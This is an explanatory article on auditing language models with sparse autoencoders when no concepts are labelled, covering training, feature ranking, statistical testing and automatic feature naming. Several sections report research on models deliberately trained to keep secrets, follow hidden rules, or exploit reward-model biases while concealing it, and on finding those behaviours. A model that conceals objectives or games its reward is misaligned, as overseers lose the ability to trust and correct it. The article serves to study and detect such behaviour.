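# Auditing language models with sparse autoencoders when no concepts are labelled

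## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does auditing without labels mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. The SAE learns this list during training, without anyone specifying which concepts should be on it. This makes SAEs interesting for auditing, which means checking a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, because an auditor can search the list for things nobody thought to test.

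Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat SAEs as a modern form of a method neuroscientists used in the 1990s. The neuroscientists broke natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers applied SAEs to small language models in 2023 and had scaled them to commercial models such as GPT-4 by mid-2024.

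### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers. SAE researchers often read activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, so an activation from halfway through the model is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

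A neuron is a single number inside a layer of a model. Reading a model one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. However, some recent work finds neurons more readable than commonly believed.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network. The network had to compress five made-up inputs into two numbers and recover all five, with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) at the end. With dense inputs, it kept the two most important and ignored the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs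 pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

When directions overlap, an input along one also registers along the others. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an input of strength 1 registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two directions. ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting a small offset removes the 0.31s, but it also lowers the reading for the real input. The network can't correct the interference well when several inputs are active at once, but this rarely happens when inputs are sparse. Interference is also much easier to limit in spaces with more dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

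It is still open whether large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a simpler case in which the directions are perpendicular, and so don't overlap, but the neurons are still polysemantic because the directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. An SAE rests on a slightly different assumption, that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from many. This assumption also has known exceptions, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces.

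### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and produces a much longer list z of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ does the zeroing. Each entry of z gives one feature's strength on a token, and the matching column of D gives that feature's direction. The full set of features is the dictionary, and its size is m. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 features for every dimension of the activation, which gave 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Meta's Llama-3-8B. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE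 with 16 million features on GPT-4.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations, and adjust E, D, b and c to make this quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, known as L1. The number λ sets the trade-off between lower error and smaller strengths. The formula needs no labels because the activation is both the input and the target.

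A small example shows what the penalty does. Let activations have only two numbers, and let the dictionary hold three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then has two exact recipes:

2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)

Both have zero error, so the first term of the loss is the same for each. The penalty is 2λ for the single feature and 2.8λ for the pair, so training pushes the encoder towards the single feature.

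Researchers want to keep the number of active features low, and counting them would give the same result here, one against two. But the count stays flat as a feature's strength shrinks, then drops suddenly when the strength reaches zero, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. The sum of the strengths does have a slope, so researchers use it as a proxy for the count.

The stand-in penalty causes two problems. First, if directions could have any length, the SAE could represent the same activation as 1 × (1.2, 1.6) instead of 2 × (0.6, 0.8), halving the penalty without becoming any sparser. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Second, the penalty makes strengths too small, which is called shrinkage. If only the third feature is in use, at strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4, the SAE gives a strength of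 1.8 instead of the correct 2.

A deeper worry is that the sparsest combination of directions may not be the one the model uses. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". In the example above, let (1, 0) stand for sidewalk, (0, 1) for tree, and (0.6, 0.8) for "sidewalktree". An activation along (0.6, 0.8) can be described more sparsely with the single "sidewalktree" direction than with sidewalk and tree, even if the model stores the two separately.

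Data in which a tree appears alone is evidence against the coined word "sidewalktree". With a dictionary of only "sidewalktree" and "sidewalk", the tree's activation (0, 1) has to be written as 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0). An SAE does not allow negative strengths, so it would need another feature meaning "no sidewalk". The paper proves a general version. It assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of true features (directions the model itself uses), and that these occur in every combination up to some maximum number at a time. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must then use at least twice that maximum number of features on some inputs. The proof does not cover things that always occur together, so an auditor whose texts never show a trigger phrase apart from its usual topic should not expect an SAE to separate them.

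### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The SAE designs in common use differ mainly in the function σ. The 2023 design uses ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, and relies on an L1 penalty to push the scores of unneeded features below zero. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted in 2024, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest scores on each token. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so a complicated token can have more than k active features and a simple one fewer. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes scores below it and leaves scores above it unchanged.

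The toy dictionary shows why the newer designs helped. Suppose the encoder scores each feature by how far the activation extends along its direction. For (1.2, 1.6) the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All are positive, so a plain ReLU keeps all three, and the reconstruction is twice as large as the activation. An offset of −1.6 on every feature sets the first two to zero, but it also reduces the third from 2.0 to 0.4. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.6 sets the first two to zero and leaves the third at 2.0, and TopK with k = 1 gives the same result.

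During BatchTopK training, whether a feature is active on a token depends on the other tokens in its batch. This would make auditing difficult, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold after training. In their measurements, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, which suggests that a fixed k for every token was too rigid. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient near each threshold, but reaching a chosen number takes repeated training runs. No design is best in every case, and Barez and colleagues caution that better sparsity and reconstruction scores do not reliably make an SAE more useful in later tasks.

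### Measuring an SAE

Two numbers turn up in nearly every SAE paper. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 between 80 and 320, so even at the top of that range fewer than one feature in 200 is active at a time in the Gemma dictionary. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE rebuilds:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

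Here x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. For a given dictionary size and training method, lowering L0 usually reduces explained variance.

Good reconstruction and sparsity do not make an SAE's features meaningful. In the limiting case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely large dictionary has a direction for every possible activation. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but it would have found no structure. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

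How good a reconstruction looks also depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by their 16-million-feature SAE. The patched model scored 98.2% on a common measure that sets zero at the model's performance with those activations deleted. Compared with other language models, it predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure is more useful to an auditor, because searching the features can't reveal activity that the reconstruction loses.

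### What a probe needs and an SAE does not

The older way to look for a concept inside a model is a linear probe. Someone collects texts with and without the concept, labels them, and fits a simple classifier to the model's activations on those texts. A logistic probe, the common form, estimates the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the vector of activations and the labelled examples determine the direction w and the offset b. A probe for flattery therefore needs examples of flattery, and it will not detect that the model has also started to favour one supplier.

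When someone can name and label a concept, a probe is generally the better tool. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review two large evaluations. In one, which used 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform classifiers built on the raw activations, even with scarce data or noisy labels. In the other, which used 500 concepts, four simple baselines, including plain prompting, beat the SAE. These results are unsurprising because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't carry information that the activation lacks.

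The same paper argues that these results do not rule out using SAEs to discover concepts. The evaluations fixed the concept in advance, whereas an audit is supposed to find it. *Position* cites work on news headlines, where researchers asked which concepts predict reader engagement. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one of the answers, a feature for mentions of being surprised or shocked. A probe could have tested whether this concept predicts engagement, but only after someone had thought of it. The argument is a sound explanation of why losing to probes does not disqualify SAEs as search tools, but it does not establish whether they beat other ways of searching.

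Auditing "without labels" means only that the auditor has no list of candidate concepts. The auditor usually still has some contrast to guide the search, such as conversations that went wrong against conversations that did not, or one model against another. The headline researchers, for example, had no labels for surprise, but they did have engagement figures for each headline. The concept can also be a familiar one. The researchers knew what surprise was, but they did not know beforehand that it was the concept they were looking for.

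### The four steps of an audit

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a three-step method for finding concepts with an SAE: turn the texts into features, select the features that predict the outcome, and have a language model describe them. An audit needs a fourth step because it aims to identify what causes the model's behaviour. Suppose a bank finds that its assistant recommends risky investments to some customers, but can't tell what triggers these recommendations.

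1. Learn. The auditor trains an SAE on the assistant's activations, or takes a published one for the same model. If the cue is rare in the training text, the dictionary may contain no feature for it.
2. Select. The auditor ranks features by how much more active they are in the conversations with risky advice. Among tens of thousands of features some will match by chance, and others will track a topic that merely accompanies the behaviour.
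3. Name. A language model compares texts that activate a selected feature with texts that do not, and proposes a description. A judge model then predicts, from the description alone, where the feature is active. A name can pass this check and still be too broad: Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scored well.
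4. Validate. The auditor removes the feature's contribution (ablation) or adds its direction while the model runs (steering), and watches whether the advice changes. Ablation may change nothing because other features carry the same concept, and steering may change the advice for reasons unrelated to the feature's name.

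## How are suspicious features picked out of tens of thousands?

The bank whose assistant gives some customers risky advice can't read every feature in an SAE's dictionary. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 65,536 features. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person more than six months of full-time work. Auditors therefore score every feature and read only those with the highest scores.

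### Four ways to rank features

The simplest score is how strongly a feature activates. The auditor runs the model on the suspect conversations and lists the strongest features. *AuditBench* (2026), a test suite of models with planted behaviours, gives investigator agents (language models that audit another model) a tool that starts by running the target model on 50 fixed prompts and keeping the 50 strongest features on each token. However, some features activate strongly on almost any text, so a conversation about shares and one about the weather can have much the same top features.

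Ranking by unusual frequency corrects for this. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted a formula that search engines use to give rare words more weight:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

Here d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average strength of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 6.9, while one with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4.

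They tried this on models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender, and gave the top-ranked features to a small auditor model. On ordinary prompts, this raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same procedure generally didn't help on the original models, which had no secret, so the ranking had detected something the training added. Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than written descriptions of features did.

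*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) applies a stricter version, which first selects only features active on fewer than 1% of tokens and adds more common ones only if places remain. This works better for finding a secret word than for finding a habit. If a feature for flattery is active on 3% of ordinary text, the filter will usually drop it, however strongly it activates in the suspect conversations.

A third approach adds a second set of texts, without the behaviour, and ranks features by how much their average activation differs between the two sets. The size of that difference depends on each feature's scale. Suppose one feature averages 5 in the suspect texts and 4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 4, while another averages 0.6 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has the larger raw difference. Dividing by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which is 0.25 for the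 first feature and 1.0 for the second, so the second now ranks higher.

The auditor can also search the features' names. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop" and found a feature with almost exactly that name. The feature led them to a text that repeated itself, whereas an ordinary search by meaning returned a text about loops. Of the four methods, this one depends most on the auditor already suspecting something.

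It also can't find a feature that has no name. Jiang and colleagues found names for only 61,521 of Goodfire's 65,536 features, and suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. If so, the missing names are among those an auditor would most want. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses features to choose training data, reports a similar problem with a public database of feature names for Gemma models. One of its four top-ranked features had no name, and three had no recorded examples to check a name against.

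Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, compared versions of all four rankings. They trained copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no by a hidden rule, such as whether a car is used. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the top-ranked features, and guessed the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the guess to new cases. For models with no training in explaining themselves, the results were:

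| Features shown to GPT-5.1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Ranked by raw strength | 73.4% |
| Ranked by yes/no difference, weighted by estimated effect on the answer | 73.6% |
| Ranked by unusual frequency | 72.3% |
| Ranked by unusual frequency, keeping only names with relevant keywords | 73.6% |

None of the rankings helped. In the used-car example, many high-scoring features concerned BMWs, car models and vehicle safety, because the prompt described a BMW. A ranked list does not separate features that respond to the subject of the prompt from those that determine the answer. But ten examples are very few for a contrast, so the result is weaker evidence about audits with thousands of transcripts.

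### From token strengths to one score per text

A feature has a separate strength on each token, but a behaviour such as risky advice belongs to a whole answer. The auditor therefore has to pool the token strengths into one number, and the pooling method can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose answers A and B are each 100 tokens long. In A, a feature has strength 8 on one token and 0 on the rest, while in B it has strength 1 on 20 tokens and 0 on the rest. A ranks higher by maximum strength, but B ranks higher by mean strength (0.2 against 0.08).

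| Pooling rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 8 | 20 |
| Present or absent | 1 | 1 |

The maximum suits a cue that appears once, such as a trigger word. The mean suits a tone that runs through the answer, but it dilutes a single cue more as the answer gets longer. The sum grows with length, so if risky advice tends to be longer, nearly every feature will look associated with it. Recording only presence or absence makes texts easy to count, but it treats a weak activation the same as a strong one.

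It also matters whether the auditor pools across tokens before or after encoding. Suppose the encoder's score for a feature, before its offset is added, is 9.6 on one of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, and the offset is −1.6. Encoding first gives the feature a strength of 8 on that one token and a mean strength of 0.08. Averaging the activations first gives a score of 0.096, which falls below zero once the offset is added, so the feature's strength is zero.

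### Testing 65,536 features at once

Some features will rank at the top even when the two sets of texts do not differ. To judge whether a feature's difference could be due to chance, an auditor can compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. With 65,536 features, about 3,277 would fall below the common threshold of 0.05 by chance alone (65,536 × 0.05).

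Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 in 10 million. The chance of even one false pass is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. But real differences also fail if they are weak.

An auditor who can tolerate some false leads might prefer to limit their share of the shortlist, called the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the outcome. A feature is selected only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a wide enough margin. In a test on sentiment classification with a small model, Pythia-70M, the method selected 129 of 512 very active features at a target rate of 10%, which would mean about 13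 false ones. The guarantee on that rate relies on approximating the features' strengths with a bell curve, a questionable fit for features that are zero on most tokens.

### Features that separate concealing from confessing answers

In a study posted on a forum, an independent researcher used the Bonferroni threshold to pick out features in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The published training data includes 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but the model admits the objective in one and conceals it in the other. The researcher ran all the answers through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50 over each answer's tokens, encoded the averages with a public SAE and tested whether each feature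 differed between the two kinds of answer.

Of the forty-three features that passed, one was active on boilerplate such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and another on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. The features showed no difference on a second dataset that contrasted exploiting the biases with not exploiting them.

Only 54 features had a p-value below 0.001, fewer than the 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 tests had worked. This suggests that many features were never active on the averaged activations and so could not pass. One of the five features listed as examples has a p-value of 4.5 in a million, which is too high to meet the cutoff.

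When the researcher averaged over the full conversation, the effect disappeared, which the researcher took to mean that the patterns are confined to the answer. But dilution is enough to explain the result. If the answer makes up a tenth of the conversation and the rest is identical in both versions, averaging shrinks the difference to a tenth of its size, and the encoder's offset can then remove it. The comparison also could not have found a pattern in the earlier turns, because identical text produces identical activations.

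The most useful check was to repeat the analysis on the original Llama, which had never had the concealment training. These are the average differences between concealing and confessing answers for four features:

| Feature | Trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (AI boilerplate) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
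| 57634 (did not pass Bonferroni) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Training seems to have created the difference for feature 33404 and greatly enlarged it for 6725. Half of the difference for 53054 was already present in the original model, and the difference for 57634 was larger in the original model than after training. A model with no objective to hide can show such differences simply because the two kinds of answer use different words.

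The published code also feeds the model each answer without the conversation that led to it. The 43 features therefore reflect how the model processes text that conceals something, which may differ from what happens inside the model while it is concealing something itself.

### When the contrast picks out wording

Bonferroni correction limits false positives that arise by chance, but it doesn't filter out real differences in wording between two sets of texts. More data makes these differences easier to detect. With thousands of answers, feature 6725's small difference had a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

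In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misleads a search. They took each feature's maximum activation in each text, ranked features by Cohen's d between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the supposed reasoning features. Two other measures of the contrast gave consistent results, so the problem does not come from Cohen's d.

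Their explanation is that sparsity favours a fixed cue over a varied behaviour. When directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose reasoning texts always contain "wait", which adds a component of strength 1 along one direction, while the reasoning itself adds a component of equal size, spread evenly over 100 directions at 0.1 each. With λ = 0.4, the SAE keeps the cue at 0.8 and erases all 100 parts of the reasoning. The contrast then picks out a feature for "wait". Real SAE training is more complicated than this model, but the insertion experiment suggests that the problem is common in practice.

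For the bank, this means matching the two sets of conversations as closely as possible. If risky advice went mostly to customers who asked about cryptocurrency, the top features will be about cryptocurrency, regardless of what triggered the advice.

### Ranking the features of a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, add a filter for relevance after the contrast. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on reward models built from small Llama models. Their texts were pairs of answers from safety datasets, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". They read each feature only at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, on the view that such tokens carry the context of the whole sentence. They summed these strengths over all chosen answers to get h⁺ and over all rejected answers to get h⁻, then scored the feature:

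s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features, and it keeps rarely active features from dominating the list. With C = 20, a feature with h⁺ = 30 and h⁻ = 10 scores 0.33, while one with h⁺ = 3 and h⁻ = 1 scores 0.08, although both are three times as active on chosen answers.

GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 rated 5. In a check on 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

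As a practical test, they used the 32 features to score the training pairs and removed the 4% with the lowest scores. The smaller reward model, retrained on the rest, scored 94.2% on a safety benchmark, up from 92.3%. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0%. The larger model's score rose from 94.9% to 96.5%, but fell slightly with random removal. The gains are modest, but they suggest the 32 features together carry useful information about the data.

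Individual features are harder to interpret. The top-ranked one, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, which means it is more active on chosen answers. Shi and colleagues read a positive score as a sign of safe behaviour, but GPT-4o described this feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The mismatch could come from refusals that repeat the harmful request, or from errors in the labels. In one pair, the chosen answer begins to explain how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, while the rejected one advises against it. The ratings can't be used to determine the cause, because the instructions give the top mark to features for either "unsafe content or refusal".

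### Comparing sets of texts

SAE features can also describe texts that another model wrote. Jiang and colleagues feed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the maximum strength of each of its 65,536 SAE features. These values form an embedding (a numerical summary of the text) in which each entry has a readable meaning. The method doesn't require access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, so it works on closed models, but it can reveal only what shows in the text.

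To compare two sets of texts, researchers counted how many texts in each set activated each feature, then ranked the features by the difference. On texts with known differences, such as film genres, the top features were usually close to the known differences. For unfamiliar texts, they renamed the top 200 features, had a language model turn the names into at most ten hypotheses, and had a judge model check each hypothesis against every text. They used this method to compare xAI's Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often.

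Jiang and colleagues also tried having a language model read the texts and propose differences directly. In most comparisons this took 2–8 times as many tokens as the sparse autoencoder method, and on average it found smaller differences. The difference in token use is largest when many models are compared, because the autoencoder embeddings can be reused. Jiang and colleagues designed the alternative methods themselves, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

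The same embeddings can show which features tend to occur together. In a sample of the training data for Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, features for maths, lists and LaTeX (code for typesetting formulas) in the prompts often occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. This was because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. Even a coding question could trigger it if the question had several parts and a character in it. A language model searching the same data had not found the pattern.

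Searching for pairs makes the multiple-comparison problem far worse, since 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs. Jiang and colleagues rely on filters, further checks and human reading to sort through the pairs. The Tulu-3 result is convincing mainly because they tested it on new prompts.

### Choices the auditor still makes

Which unlabelled features are selected depends partly on the texts researchers choose. If none of *AuditBench*'s 50 prompts triggers a hidden behaviour, ranking the features they activate is unlikely to reveal it. Researchers also choose the texts used to name features. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a study of what Chinese models know about politically sensitive topics, removed texts with related keywords before naming features, so that the examples would not reveal the answers. An auditor of a real model would want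 the examples to reveal the answers, and so would include such texts.

Choosing the contrast also takes judgement. Someone had to decide which answers counted as concealing and which as confessing, and *SAFER* depends on its annotators' view of which answer was better. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the decision to the user, who can rank and filter a table of features that shows the model's error rate on the texts that activate each one. Computing these error rates still requires texts labelled with the correct answers.

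The last step is deciding which features look suspicious. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model for the most "significant, interesting differences", which leaves the meaning of "interesting" to that model. *AuditBench*'s tool uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to discard features it classifies as low-level or syntactic. The tool also drops tokens whose active features do not form a coherent group, using a cutoff that the researchers tuned. This filtering makes the results much easier to read, but a similar filter might have removed the features for lists and LaTeX that led to Tulu-3's stray phrase.

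## How do features get their names, and can the names be trusted?

Ranking gives the bank's auditor a list of feature numbers, such as 33404. Another language model usually writes the name beside each number, so a name like "financial risk" is that model's guess about what the feature responds to.

### How automatic naming works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published a pipeline with three steps:

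1. Collect texts. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. Propose a name. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description of the pattern.
3. Test the name. A judge model read the description and tried to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages.

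The first step can yield no examples from which to name a feature. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features per layer were never active in the sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. This is another reason to include texts like the suspect conversations when naming features.

The second step limits a name to patterns that fit in 32 tokens, or about 25 words. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that track longer stretches of text. If the bank's assistant recommends risky investments only to customers who mentioned a divorce several messages earlier, the 25 words around the active token may not include the divorce.

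### Simulation scoring and detection scoring

The older way to test a name is simulation scoring, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for single neurons. The judge predicts the feature's strength on each token from the name, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Suppose the real strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the judge missed the weaker activation.

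In detection scoring, a judge uses the feature's name to decide whether each whole passage activates the feature. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so guessing scores 50%. They drew the activating passages equally from ten bands of activation strength, so a name that misses weak activations scores lower. They also used a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. A name can identify the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it, or the reverse, so they recommend using both tests.

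Detection also costs much less than simulation. With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. Detection and simulation scores agree about equally well with human ratings of names (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60), and fuzzing scores agree slightly better (0.69).

A high detection score is some evidence that a feature is worth naming. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, some features reappear and others don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that reappeared had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as those that didn't. Their names more often described phrases or broad groups of meaning, while the other features' names more often described punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. However,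 Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with random directions can also get high naming scores.

### Why names fail

A common cause of inaccurate names is that the naming model reads only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that, on average, 85% of the texts the judge picked out using a feature's name did activate the feature, but the judge found only 64% of the texts that activated it. The paper attributes the misses to names that describe the strongest examples and ignore weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues saw the same pattern, but when they drew examples from the full range of strengths, some names became too broad to be useful.

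Weak activations matter in an audit because the audit may find no strong ones. In the study of concealing and confessing answers, feature activations differed between the two kinds of answer by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average. A name based on a feature's strongest activations may not describe what the feature responds to when it activates this weakly.

Other names are plausible but wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their automatic names. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it, and the feature actually responded to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another as third-person singular verbs, but that one responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A list of such titles contains many third-person verbs, so the mistake is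 easy to make from activating examples alone.

A single name also can't describe a feature that responds to several unrelated patterns. *SAGE* (2025) therefore has an agent test several candidate descriptions of each feature. Other features have no simple pattern in their inputs, such as one Paulo and colleagues found that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have little in common except what is likely to come next.

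### Scores that cannot detect a broad name

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct name is "pet". There are three obvious ways to score a name:

| Name | Share of active pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that are active | Overlap (both / either) |
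|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature responds to pets, the names "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" get the same precision. Only the overlap distinguishes the right name from both alternatives. Checking a name by reading a feature's top examples and asking whether they fit measures recall, so it can't show that the name is too broad.

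Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making the labels for a correct concept too narrow or too broad and checking whether each score fell. Only five passed, including the overlap, plain correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top examples and random ones, as researchers usually do in simulation scoring.

### What a 90% score means for a rare feature

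Even a good score can mislead if the test contains far more activating passages than ordinary text does. Suppose a feature is active on 1 passage in 10,000. Its name leads the judge to say "active" for 90% of the passages that activate it and "inactive" for 90% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, the judge scores 90%. In a million ordinary passages, the results would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
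|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts active | 90 | 99,990 |
| Judge predicts inactive | 10 | 899,910 |

Of the 100,080 passages predicted to activate the feature, only 90 do, or about 1 in 1,100. F1, which passed the tests above, is 0.90 on the balanced set but 0.002 here.

These numbers are realistic. Paulo and colleagues report that each feature's activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. For half of its "active" predictions to be right, the judge could wrongly label only about 1 in 11,000 inactive passages as active. A test with 100 inactive passages is far too small to measure that rate. A judge that makes no mistakes on those 100 passages could still have a true error rate of 3%, in which case only about 1 in 300 of its "active" predictions would be right.

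The SAE shows directly where a feature is active, so the auditor doesn't need the name for that. Drawing conclusions from the name is risky. In this example the name fits about a tenth of all text, while the feature is active on a ten-thousandth. If the name is "financial advice", the feature must respond to something much narrower. To check the name, the auditor can collect 100 passages that fit it and count how many activate the feature. In this example, probably none would.

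### InterpAgent

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, treat a feature's name as a hypothesis to test and revise. Their system, InterpAgent, uses one agent to find features and another to name them.

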